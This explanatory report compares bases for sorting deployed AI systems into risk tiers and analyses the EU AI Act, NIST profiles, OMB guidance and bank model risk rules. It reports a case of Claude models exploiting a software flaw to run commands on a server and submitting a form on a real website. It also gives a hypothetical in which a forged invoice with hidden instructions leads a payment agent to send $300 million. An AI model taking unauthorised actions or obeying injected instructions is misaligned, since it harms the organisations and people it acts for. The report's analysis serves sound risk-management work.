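# Classifying deployed AI systems by the worst harm they can cause

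## What a risk tier is and what it can be based on

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence commonly sort AI systems into risk tiers. A risk tier is a category that fixes in advance how much testing a system gets before release, who has to approve it, and how closely people monitor it in use. Any such scheme needs a classification basis, which is the property of a system that decides its tier. Some schemes use who owns or runs the system, some use its intended purpose, and some use how capable its model is. Another possible basis is the most serious harm the system could cause in the setting where it runs. The choice of basis matters because the same system can be in the top tier on one basis and the bottom tier on another.

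*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts a company's AI agents into three tiers and recommends different controls for each. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The paper recommends controls such as documentation and audit logs for the lowest tier, a kill switch and closer monitoring for the middle tier, and validation by a third party for the top tier.

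*Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), published by the US Commerce Department's NTIA after a public consultation, favours tiers because they scale obligations to a system's risks and capabilities. One commenter had proposed a "baseline plus" arrangement, with a common minimum for every system and extra duties for higher tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, argues that tiers also force a company to decide beforehand which levels of risk are unacceptable and what it will do on reaching them. The memo defines tiers as sorting systems by expected harm, which is severity weighted by probability. This basis is common, but tiers can work without it.

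### Three deployments and the terms that describe them

Three invented cases make the vocabulary concrete.

- **The CV tool.** A 40-person engineering firm uses a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for each vacancy. It runs on a mid-priced commercial model, and the office manager usually interviews the top five.
- **The coding agent.** An electricity company's engineers use an internal agent that writes control software and can release it to power plants totalling 4,000 megawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. It runs on an older model on the company's own servers.
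- **The chatbot.** A large retailer offers its customers a chatbot built on the strongest model it could buy. The chatbot can look up orders but change nothing, and it has a long-term memory of what each customer has told it.

Each of these is a *deployment*: a model together with the tools, data, permissions, users and downstream systems around it in one setting. The retailer's model behind a read-only chat window is one deployment, and the same model with authority to issue refunds would be another. The deployment is the unit because, as *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) states, risk arises when somebody uses an AI system for a particular decision and is not intrinsic to the system. The paper therefore considers both how much weight the output carries against other evidence and the consequences of a wrong decision. If the office manager reads every application anyway, the CV tool's ranking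 matters much less.

*Reach* is everything a deployment can affect, directly or through other systems and people. Practitioners often call this "blast radius", but Liu and colleagues use that phrase for the scale of potential harm and "system reach" for the systems an agent can access. An agent can have little system reach and still be able to cause harm on a large scale. For example, a coding agent might have access to only one release server, but if that server supplies software to power plants, the agent could affect millions of people.

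The standard definitions of *hazard* and *harm* come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. If faulty control software wrecks a turbine, the software is the hazard and the damage is the harm. This definition of harm fits AI imperfectly, because an applicant whom the CV tool ranks last for having a foreign surname has suffered neither injury nor property damage. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so it includes discrimination.

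*Severity* is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. It is low if the chatbot gives a customer the wrong delivery date, and much higher if the chatbot tells someone else in the household about an illness the customer once mentioned. *AI Harmonics* (2025) assigns severity separately to each group a system can affect, which is useful when a failure is trivial for the operator but serious for someone else.

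*Likelihood* causes much of the trouble with these terms because it depends on which event one counts, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. If the chatbot discloses something private in one conversation in a million, the likelihood per conversation is negligible. But if the retailer has two million conversations a year, each with the same independent chance of a disclosure, the probability of at least one within the year is about 86%. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants a low tier will prefer the per-conversation figure.

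Safety engineers use *risk* to mean the probability of a harm together with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that economists sometimes use the word for variability under uncertainty. An older formula from safety engineering defines risk by a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. For the coding agent, the scenario might be a faulty update that shuts down several plants on a cold evening. Worst-case classification sets the tier by the scenario and its consequences, without the likelihood.

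Strictly speaking, a worst-case "risk tier" grades hazards rather than risks. OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, defines the level of a hazard by the severity and extent of the harm it can cause, with no mention of probability. The term "risk tier" is still in common use, and it causes little confusion as long as readers remember that these tiers leave out probability.

### Four bases for a tier

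**Owner or organisational location** is the easiest property for an organisation to observe about its own systems. Someone there knows whether a system is for staff or customers, whether the operator is public or private, and roughly how large it is. Legislation uses such distinctions too. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment therefore does not apply to a system that stays inside the company. It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal systems, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out readings that would include them and others that would not.

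The label "internal" describes a system's users but doesn't limit its effects. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than their public counterparts, because developers run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request and may let them change experimental code or start training runs. Internal systems can also act outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved US government sites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, so the cases are evidence of how far internal systems can reach but only weak evidence of how severe the harm could be. Regulators would also find this basis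 hard to apply, since internal systems produce none of the user reports and press coverage that reveal public ones.

To classify a system by **intended use**, the classifier reads a statement of its purpose and checks it against a list. This takes little effort and can be done before the system exists. Unlike the other low-effort bases, it also reflects that ranking job applicants is more sensitive than ranking holiday photographs. But the supplier writes the statement. A coding agent's purpose could be described as "software development" or "maintaining power plant controls", and the two descriptions could lead to different tiers. People also use systems in ways the supplier didn't intend, which is why ISO/IEC tells drafters of standards to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse alongside intended use. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the example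 of very long chatbot conversations, which can make a model's safety training less effective. It compares this to the "ordinary abuse" that carmakers must allow for, even if the contract forbids it.

**Capability** means what the model can do, which someone has to test. Caputo and colleagues regard capability tests as relatively simple to carry out, and the classifier doesn't have to estimate how likely or severe a harm would be. One set of results can also be used for every customer of a model. But Caputo and colleagues caution that a model may be strong in one dangerous skill and weak in related ones, that tests give only a lower bound on what it can do, and that the results don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

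A larger gap in capability scores is that they leave out the setting. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to advanced AI, adds separate axes for the setting because the same capability has different worst-case consequences in different domains. It also grades autonomy from 0, where a system only answers prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. The top two levels push a system towards the highest tier even when its capability scores alone would put it one tier lower. That seems right, and it implies that a model's test results are not enough to classify a system.

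A tier based on **worst-case harm** reflects the most severe credible outcome of the deployment. An outcome is credible if someone can describe and defend a specific causal path to it, though it is hard to say where credible ends and merely conceivable begins. This basis takes the most work to establish at the outset, because the classifier has to find out what the deployment affects, trace those effects through systems that may belong to others, and then grade the resulting harm. Gasiola and colleagues explain that grading is difficult because some harms are intangible, people perceive the same loss differently, and effects far downstream are hard to count. Money is a poor common unit for comparing harms. An EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred, and it is not obvious what that figure implies for the severity of a blackout. They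 conclude that harms can still be ranked by severity, which is enough for assigning tiers.

Worst-case classification does save work, because it doesn't require an estimate of probability. Making one can mean going through billions of log entries, and harms that have never occurred leave nothing to count. Anyone who takes "never observed" to mean "probability zero" also has a reason to collect less data, which Gasiola and colleagues call a form of "risk hacking". Like worst-case classification, the "severity-first" approach they describe starts with severity, but the regulator then seeks probability estimates where the severity is high.

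Classifying a system by its worst possible harm ignores how often harm occurs. A system that does a small amount of harm to many people every day has a mild worst case. For example, each social media post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the total effect may still be large. A scheme based only on the worst single outcome will put such a system in too low a tier, unless it also counts the accumulated effect as an outcome.

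### The same deployments on each basis

The four bases put the three deployments in four different orders.

| Basis | CV tool | Coding agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location (outside users rank higher) | Joint last | Joint last | First |
| Intended use | First | Joint last | Joint last |
| Capability of the model | Second | Last | First |
| Worst-case harm | Behind the agent | First | Behind the agent |

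Ranking by location puts the chatbot first because it alone has users outside the organisation. Ranking by firm size would put the coding agent level with the chatbot and the CV tool last. Ranking by intended use puts the CV tool first, since recruitment is a sensitive purpose (the EU AI Act lists it as high-risk), while customer service and software development, described only in those terms, are not. Ranking by capability depends on which model each firm happened to install, so the coding agent comes last because it uses an older model. Only ranking by worst-case harm takes account of the power plants. The order of the other two systems then depends on how features like long-term memory are scored, which a later comparison of scoring rules has to settle.

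These are constructed cases, chosen to make the bases disagree. In a real inventory the bases will often agree, because companies tend to give their strongest models the most consequential work. The disagreements matter when a basis that is easy to apply ranks a dangerous deployment lowest. Capability ranks the coding agent lowest outright, while location and intended use rank it tied for lowest.

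### What a worst-case tier leaves open

A risk tier reflects how bad a failure could be. The coding agent is in the top tier because it could cause a blackout, and that classification would be correct even if the engineers used it for twenty years without a bad release. A clean record alone therefore doesn't justify moving the agent to a lower tier, but removing its permission to release software would.

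The tier also doesn't settle whether to deploy the system. That decision requires estimating the risk that remains once the controls are working and judging whether it is tolerable, which ISO/IEC ties to society's current values and to considerations such as cost. Caputo and colleagues want risk managers to weigh the benefits too, but consider them even harder to measure than the risks. A system's purpose can change the decision even when the possible harm is the same. For example, the EU AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The electricity company could deploy its agent the same week it assigns it to the top tier, provided that the required controls are running and the company can justify the remaining risk. The retailer could scrap its chatbot despite placing it in the lowest tier, because customers prefer to phone.

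## The EU AI Act: sorting by intended purpose

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their suppliers' intended use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law, shows the scheme as a pyramid. Prohibited practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems that the Act leaves unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules based on their capabilities.

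Most of the Act's obligations for systems apply to the high-risk tier, and the *provider* has to work out whether its system belongs there. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes "own use", so an electricity company that built its own coding agent would probably be both provider and deployer.

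### Prohibited practices

Classification starts with Article 5, which bans certain practices outright. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, shows that these include social scoring, predicting crimes purely from a person's profile, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. The scraping ban applies whether or not a provider's database is harmful. The ban on manipulation, however, applies only to systems that distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, whether they were built to do this or simply have that effect.

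Amendments in July 2026 made Article 5 depend even less on a system's stated purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. They also cover a general image generator, even one described as a tool for artists, if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't installed adequate safeguards.

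### High-risk products

A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first, Article 6(1), covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. The system is high-risk if it is itself such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. This last condition is a rough test of danger, because product law generally requires outside assessment only for more hazardous products. AI in machinery now mostly follows machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028.

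The term "safety component" also matters for the coding agent because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses covers safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1b) confirms that the failure test applies to health and safety even when the provider sells the system as a convenience or a way to improve performance.

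The failure test is close to worst-case classification, since it depends on consequences and not on probability. It fits awkwardly with the Omnibus's explanation, which describes a safety function as a purpose the provider determines. A long winter blackout can endanger health, so there is a good argument that the coding agent is a safety component. The electricity company could reply that a tool for writing software is not part of the electricity supply. That reply is weaker for an agent that releases updates directly to power plants than for one whose code engineers install by hand.

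### High-risk uses

The other way into the tier is Article 6(2), which refers to a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat the list of these uses as exhaustive and call a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether the system is on the list. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

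Small differences in purpose can therefore change a system's classification. At an automated border gate, a system that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip is outside the biometric entries, because it only confirms that the traveller owns the passport. If the same gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the system performs remote biometric identification and is high-risk. A system that scores individuals' credit is high-risk, but one that scores only companies isn't, although wrongly refusing a company a loan could put many people out of work.

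The CV tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The office manager's interviews don't change this. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it can't take the system out of Annex III. Human oversight is instead one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This avoids a weakness of schemes that put a system in a lower tier if a human reviews its output, since a provider could then lower its system's tier by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

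### Exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the draft guidelines, the provider only has to show that the system meets one of four conditions, even if some risk remains. The guidelines rule out any separate assessment of harm.

| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
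| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for an assessor |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for consistency | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
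| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

All four conditions concern how much the system influences a decision, not how severe the consequences could be. The European Commission applies the preparatory-task condition regardless of the field, so a tool that only indexes documents could qualify in an asylum case as easily as in a school admission. That is reasonable if the tool has no influence on the decision, but indexing errors can affect it. If the tool files a key medical report under the wrong applicant, the official may never see it, and the possible harm is much greater in the asylum case.

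A system that profiles people cannot use the exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health or reliability. The CV tool profiles applicants, so it would remain high-risk even if its supplier managed to present the ranking as preparatory. The rule also applies when the people profiled are not the system's main subjects. One example in the draft is a tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies. It could otherwise be exempt, but it isn't because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

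Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, a requirement that the Omnibus simplified but kept. A national authority can review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### General-purpose systems and chains of agents

Sorting by stated purpose works best for products with a single use. Paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles covers systems without one, including many AI assistants. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system is then high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given its capabilities.

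If a company advertises an assistant for "any task at work", that includes ranking job applicants, so the assistant would be high-risk unless the company excludes recruitment and the other listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertisements showed a manager using the assistant to shortlist candidates. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this approach "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules that could cover providers and deployers of chatbots and agents.

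The paragraph makes it harder to avoid the high-risk tier with a vague description. But the tier still depends on the provider's wording, so two identical assistants could fall in different tiers because one provider wrote its exclusions more carefully. The draft also awkwardly treats a foreseeable high-risk use as intended if the provider fails to exclude it, but as misuse if the provider excludes it properly, even though the possible harm is the same.

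Customers can move a system into the high-risk tier by changing its purpose. If the retailer began using its customer chatbot to rank job applicants, it would take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. The original supplier would normally have to help by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes. Under the Omnibus, the supplier does not have this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives suppliers another reason to write exclusions, and the retailer might have to assess the system with little information about how it works.

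A company could split a high-risk task among a chain of agents that each look harmless. One agent might extract details from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third write the shortlist. The European Commission would assess the three together because their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so the extraction agent couldn't be exempted on its own. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons called this "a particularly helpful signal" given the growing use of agents.

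The draft is less clear about the limits of the rule. Paragraph 75 applies it to linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose, and paragraph 76 still allows exemptions for procedural functions that are separable. Paragraph 90, read literally, would deny the exemption to any listed system that is part of an agentic system. The narrower reading makes more sense, because a duplicate-file detector doesn't gain influence over a decision just by running alongside an agent.

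### Where severity and ownership come in

The Act does use detailed severity criteria, but mainly for changing the list. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already there. Osborne Clarke's text of the article includes these considerations:

- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or hit one group disproportionately
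- whether the people affected can realistically opt out, and how vulnerable they are in relation to the deployer
- how autonomously the system acts, and whether a human can override it
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome

The Commission must not count an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This rule is useful because a later correction often doesn't undo the damage. A job applicant who wins an appeal a year after an unfair rejection may have spent that year without work.

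Article 7 is only partly a worst-case test, because the Commission also considers how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, what benefits it is likely to bring, and whether existing law offers redress. This fits the Act's definition of risk, which includes the probability of harm.

The restriction to eight areas matters more for severe harms. An agent that runs a commercial laboratory making synthetic DNA would probably fall outside all of them. If someone showed that the agent could supply material for a dangerous pathogen, the Commission still couldn't add that use under Article 7, and the EU would have to amend the Act itself.

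Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who operates them. A private contractor's targeting system is therefore outside the Act, but military ownership alone wouldn't exclude an army hospital's diagnostic system that was also used for civilians. The exclusion removes some of the systems with the gravest possible harms from the Act's classification scheme.

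The operator's identity matters more in Annex III entries that concern public authorities. These entries also cover private firms to which an authority delegates its work, so the authority can't avoid the rules by outsourcing. They don't cover firms acting on their own behalf. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm isn't acting for the police, so its system isn't high-risk under the law enforcement heading, even though a false alarm could bring an innocent client under suspicion.

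### Dates and the status of the guidelines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

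Systems already on the market by the relevant cut-off date are generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. This makes the rules predictable for companies, but an old system can do as much damage as a new one.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the European Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In September the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online help page, still referred to the draft. Paragraph 12 in particular could change before adoption, because it might affect many products.

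### The separate track for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own systems. The Act doesn't sort such models by intended purpose. Article 51 places models with high-impact capabilities in the top category, "systemic risk". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

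The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results, and number of users.

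Training computation is easy to check and available before release, but it is a crude measure of danger. Like capability scores, it doesn't account for where a model is used, so the electricity company's older model might fall below the threshold even though it is connected to the power plants.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from 2025, adds finer tiers for models with systemic risk. A company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. These tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company can also include other measures, such as risk estimates. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles in managing these risks that the Code requires the company to allocate: oversight, ownership, support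 and monitoring, and assurance. Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

### Legal certainty and rights

Besides taking little effort, sorting by use offers legal certainty, because a system's classification holds in every EU country. A closed list also exempts most systems from the high-risk duties, including most of those in the eight areas.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the list covers a system. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 business AI systems under the draft law. It judged 18% high-risk, 42% not high-risk and 40% unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. The sample doesn't represent the whole market, and the final Act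 and the 2026 guidelines have since settled some of the questions. But the Commission needed nearly 150 pages to explain Annex III alone, which suggests that even a short list of uses needs a lot of interpretation.

Use-based sorting has a stronger advantage in protecting rights. The European Commission justifies the high-risk status of remote biometric identification partly by the feeling of surveillance it can create, which may discourage people from attending a protest. A severity scale that measured only casualties and financial losses would put such a system near the bottom. This is a good reason to reject that scale, but a weaker objection to worst-case classification itself, because a severity scale can also include discrimination and loss of freedom.

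### What a worst-case classifier can borrow

The Article 7 criteria would work for individual deployments with little change. A classifier could also adopt the rule that linked components count as one system, since examining each agent in a chain separately may not reveal the worst outcome the chain can cause. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" provides a starting list of severe outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Registering exemptions is also worth copying, because it lets outsiders see which systems a provider has moved to a lower tier.

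Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate and reduce the risks from foreseeable misuse, but only once the system is classified as high-risk. If a provider has properly excluded all high-risk uses, this duty may never apply to its system. A worst-case classification would need to include foreseeable misuse from the start, provided someone could describe a credible path from the misuse to the harm.

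The high-risk tier is also very broad. A tool that ranks applicants for a 40-person firm and a safety component in a national electricity grid fall under the same chapter of requirements. Each provider's own risk management determines how much stricter the controls on the grid system are.

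## NIST profiles and bank model tiers

The EU AI Act fixes a system's tier by law, while most American guidance leaves the tiers to the organisation. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. It describes four functions for an organisation: *govern* (set policies and assign responsibility), *map* (establish where a system will run and whom it could affect), *measure* (test the system and track its risks) and *manage* (prioritise risks and respond to them).

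The NIST framework sets no tiers, and each organisation chooses its own risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. NIST comes closest to a fixed limit when it advises organisations to stop developing or using a system if severe harm is already occurring or a risk is catastrophic, until they can manage the risk. The organisation still decides which risks count as catastrophic.

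### What the profiles go by

A profile adapts the four functions to a particular technology, sector or use. NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, from confidently stated falsehoods to help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions against each. For example, it suggests that organisations defining their own risk tiers consider harm to public safety, the potential for malicious use, and dependencies on other IT systems, among other factors. These factors would suit a worst-case classification well, but the profile doesn't weight them or set boundaries between tiers.

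Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on 7 April that NIST's next profile would cover a specific sector, critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to point operators to practices they should consider and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. *Concept Note* gives examples that include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own and autonomous vehicles with a conventional fail-safe controller. Its web page, last updated on 7 April, lists no draft of the profile and invites volunteers to join a group that will comment on it.

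A third project groups AI systems by type. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an *overlay* selects and adjusts controls from it for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and developers' security. Until 20 October 2026, the title referred to "Securing AI Systems". An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name doesn't mean that the overlays are for more capable systems. Since the concept paper of August 2025, NIST has added only an annotated outline for predictive AI to the project's page, in January 2026. The page lists no draft for agents.

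| Document | Organised by | Status | Where the three deployments fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | Technology | Published 2024 | All three, if their models are generative |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Sector | Concept note | Coding agent only |
| SP 800-53 overlays | Type of system | Concept paper and one outline | Chatbot with assistants, coding agent with single agents, CV tool with assistants or predictive AI |

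None of these groupings indicates how much harm a deployment could do. The critical infrastructure profile could apply to the coding agent and also to a tool that drafts the electricity company's staff newsletter. A team of agents that books meeting rooms would come under the multi-agent overlay, while an agent that controls power plants on its own would come under the single-agent one. The groupings still help in choosing which controls a system needs, because agents that exchange messages can mislead each other. Federal agencies use the catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines to decide how strict the controls should be. The baseline depends on the highest impact rating a system receives (the "high-water mark" in the FIPS 199 standard).

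### High-impact AI in federal agencies

Federal agencies have less freedom than companies to choose their own tiers. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which places stricter requirements on "high-impact" AI. This single category replaced the previous administration's multi-level system, according to *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025), a summary by the consultancy ML Strategies.

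Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* quotes the definition of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in areas such as civil rights and privacy, access to credit, housing and employment, and human health and safety.

The category therefore depends on the effect of a decision, but the memorandum also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as determining the terms of federal employment. Under the EU AI Act, a use generally has to be on the Annex III list to be high-risk. Under M-25-21, an unlisted use can be high-impact if it meets the definition, and an agency can argue that a listed use doesn't meet it. The memorandum's approach is better suited to new kinds of agent, because the stricter rules can apply without anyone amending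 a list. The definition also covers "actions", so it can include an agent shutting off a water supply even if no official made a decision.

Agencies are most likely to dispute the "principal basis" part of the definition. In August 2026 the federal personnel agency, OPM, interpreted the term for recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OPM says an output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, because the official's review has to provide its own justification for the decision. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported that uses supporting the evaluation of applicants would probably fall outside the high-impact category on this reading.

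The European Commission takes nearly the opposite position and keeps the CV tool in the high-risk tier despite the office manager's interviews. OPM's test is reasonable for the applicants an official reviews, but ranking tools also affect the others. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 applications and an official carefully reviews only the 50 that a tool ranks highest. The official has an independent basis for choosing among those 50, but the agency rejects the other 1,950 solely on the tool's ranking.

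An agency must apply minimum practices to high-impact AI and safely stop using any system that doesn't comply. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, but the agency must publish each waiver and report it to OMB. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial software together, but they must report each high-impact use individually. This exception is sensible because an ordinary office product can have serious effects when an agency uses it to decide benefit claims.

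Waivers could weaken the category considerably, because a tier no longer fixes the controls in advance if one official can remove them for a particular system. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported in October that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its prohibitions, which alarmed some experts.

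### How banks decide which models matter

Banks have more experience than most organisations in matching oversight to consequences, because American regulators have asked them to do it for their models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In this guidance, a "model" is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A formula that predicts which borrowers will default is a typical example.

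The regulators ask banks to consider three properties of a model:

- **Inherent risk** comes from the way the model works. It rises with the model's complexity and the number of important assumptions, and it also depends on the quality of the data.
- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it with a number, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.
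- **Purpose** is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally ranks above one that doesn't.

Exposure and purpose together make up *materiality*, and a model can be highly material because of either. A model that chooses recipients for an advertising campaign has little materiality. A simple formula that calculates a bank's legally required capital could be highly material despite its low inherent risk. Banks should examine highly material models more rigorously. For immaterial models, it may be enough to list them, monitor their performance, and watch for conditions that would make them material.

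Materiality is the closest concept in bank guidance to a worst-case tier. Roughly, inherent risk is how likely a model is to be wrong, and materiality is how much an error would matter to the bank. SR 26-2 combines the two into an overall "model risk" but doesn't give a formula or specify a number of tiers.

The regulators also advise banks to assess models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. Ten minor models that all use the same house price index could fail at once, so a bank that rated each one separately might miss its largest potential loss. The same problem arises when many AI deployments use one underlying model.

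### Why portfolio size works for loans and fails for agents

Portfolio size is a good approximation of the largest possible loss when a model can only affect that portfolio. Suppose a model approves loans to small businesses, and the bank has $2 billion outstanding in these loans. If the model's errors cause an extra 10% of the balance to default, and the bank recovers 60% of the defaulted amount, the bank loses:

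$2 billion × 10% × 40% = $80 million

If every borrower defaults and the bank recovers nothing, it loses the full $2 billion. Leaving aside fines and lawsuits, that is the most it can lose, and any likely loss is smaller. A model with a portfolio a hundred times smaller has an upper limit a hundred times smaller, so a bank that ranks its lending models by portfolio size also ranks them by their largest possible direct loss.

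Now suppose the same bank has an agent that pays its suppliers. The invoices total $20 million a month, so if the bank treats them as the agent's portfolio, the exposure is 1% of the lending model's. To do its job, the agent can send payments of up to $5 million each from the bank's main account, with no limit on their number. A criminal sends it a forged invoice containing hidden instructions, and it makes 60 maximum payments before anyone notices:

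60 × $5 million = $300 million

| | Lending model | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Loss in the example | $80 million | $300 million |
| Loss as a share of portfolio | 4% | 1,500% |
| What limits the loss | The amount lent | The agent's permissions and the time until someone stops it |

The $20 million figure measures the work the bank gave the agent, but the possible loss depends on what else the agent could do with the same permissions. If the bank capped total payments at $10 million a day and would notice a problem within a day, the largest loss through this route would fall to $10 million, even though the invoices would stay the same size.

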